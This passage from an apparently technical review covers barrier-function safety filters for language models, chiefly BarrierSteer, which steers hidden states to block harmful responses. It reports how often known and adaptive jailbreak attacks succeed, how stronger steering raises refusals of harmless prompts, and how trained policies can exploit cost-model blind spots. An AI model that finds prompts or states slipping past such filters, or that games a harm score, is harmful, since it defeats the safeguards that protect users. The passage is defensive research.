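In 150 simulated trials of a tiny two-token model with ε = 0.1, neither filter let the state cross the limit. The median closest distance to the limit was 0.080 with the CBF filter and 0.340 with the new one, but the new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. Its margin still fell below the required 0.1 in 1.3% of trials, probably because the program updated the control only at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. With an adversarial disturbance of size 0.10, the state crossed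 the limit in 55% of trials under the CBF filter and 18% under the new one. At 0.20, the figures were 78% and 65%, so the extra clearance offered little protection against larger disturbances.

### Steering hidden states

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a method called BarrierSteer on complete language models. It acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They trained a five-layer network b to be non-negative on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. Each response's single label applies to all its tokens, so the harmless opening of a harmful response counts as unsafe.

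For each new token, BarrierSteer does the following:

1. Compute the hidden state hₜ at layer 20. If b(hₜ) is zero or higher, leave it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, treat the change from the previous token's hidden state, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the requested control.
3. Find the closest control u that satisfies ∇b(hₜ)·u ≥ −αb(hₜ).
4. Replace hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u and let the model continue.

Suppose a hidden state were a single number and b(h) = 1 − h. If the previous state is 0.9 and the new one is 1.2, b is −0.2 at the new state. With α = 0.01, u can be at most −0.002, so the new state becomes 0.898. With α = 1, it becomes 0.7. When there are several learned barriers, BarrierSteer combines them into a smooth approximation of their minimum. A formula then gives the correction in 2.4 milliseconds per steered token. SaP, the most similar earlier method, uses gradient descent and takes 191 milliseconds.

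Some of the usual CBF assumptions hold by construction. The network b is smooth, and the filter can move a hidden state in any direction, so a suitable control exists wherever the slope of b isn't zero. BarrierSteer can therefore omit the decrease term that designers normally include when training a neural CBF.

BarrierSteer assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the control directs, but this holds only for a single step. After the correction, the language model computes the next hidden state from the next token and the text before it, and that state can lie far outside the safe set. A robot's next position, by contrast, is always close to its last one. Tran and colleagues therefore claim only a local guarantee, which also depends on whether the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. The filter can correct each bad state as it appears, but the CBF theorem no longer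 implies that a response that starts safe stays safe.

BarrierSteer's barriers were trained on responses to nine kinds of attack prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and tested on 80 new requests. The tests also included an adaptive attack, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training. The table shows results without and with BarrierSteer at α = 0.01. The refusal column gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

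| Model | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Refusals | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

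BarrierSteer blocked nearly all of the known attacks, but its protection against the adaptive attack varied widely. Tran and colleagues say the models remained useful, and most of the results support this. The exception is Qwen2-1.5B, whose mathematics accuracy fell by almost half, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

Steering strength has no hard limit, unlike a car's braking force, but strong steering damages the model's other abilities. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success from 24.8% to 2.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%.

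Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, each for a different category of harm. Without steering, 22.8% of responses to a mixed set of test prompts were harmful. A single barrier lowered this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together lowered it to 0.9%.

### From a harm score to harm

ZO-LBPG, HC-RLHF and BarrierSteer can at best provide guarantees about a score. As with any learned barrier, a guarantee about harm itself would require a bound on how far the score can understate it. Singh and colleagues show how to use such a bound when a smooth copy replaces a non-smooth classifier, but none of these methods includes a bound on the gap between a classifier and people's judgment of harm.

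A cost model that is accurate on a test set can still misjudge the trained policy's responses, because training favours helpful responses with low cost scores, including harmful ones that the cost model fails to recognize. If the cost model overstates the policy's margin by 0.3 on average, a measured margin of 0.17, like ZO-LBPG's, corresponds to a true margin of −0.13.

The language-model experiment with ZO-LBPG couldn't detect such exploitation, because Beaver's cost model supplied both the simulated judgments and the final measurements. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge to compare Llama's responses to 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. This suggests that the improvement wasn't just an error in the cost model, though the difference is only about two standard errors. Comparing two models also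 can't show whether either meets a limit on harm.

The adaptive attack on BarrierSteer comes closest to a test of optimization against the score, although it searches for prompts instead of training the model. A successful attack may have found hidden states that b wrongly scores as safe, or states that b correctly scores as unsafe but the filter corrects too weakly. The results for Qwen2-1.5B suggest that weak correction was part of the problem, since stronger steering stopped most of the attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, and the known attacks never succeeded. The adaptive attack's success rate, however, had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the runs. Barriers that stopped every known attack therefore differed greatly in how well they withstood the adaptive one.
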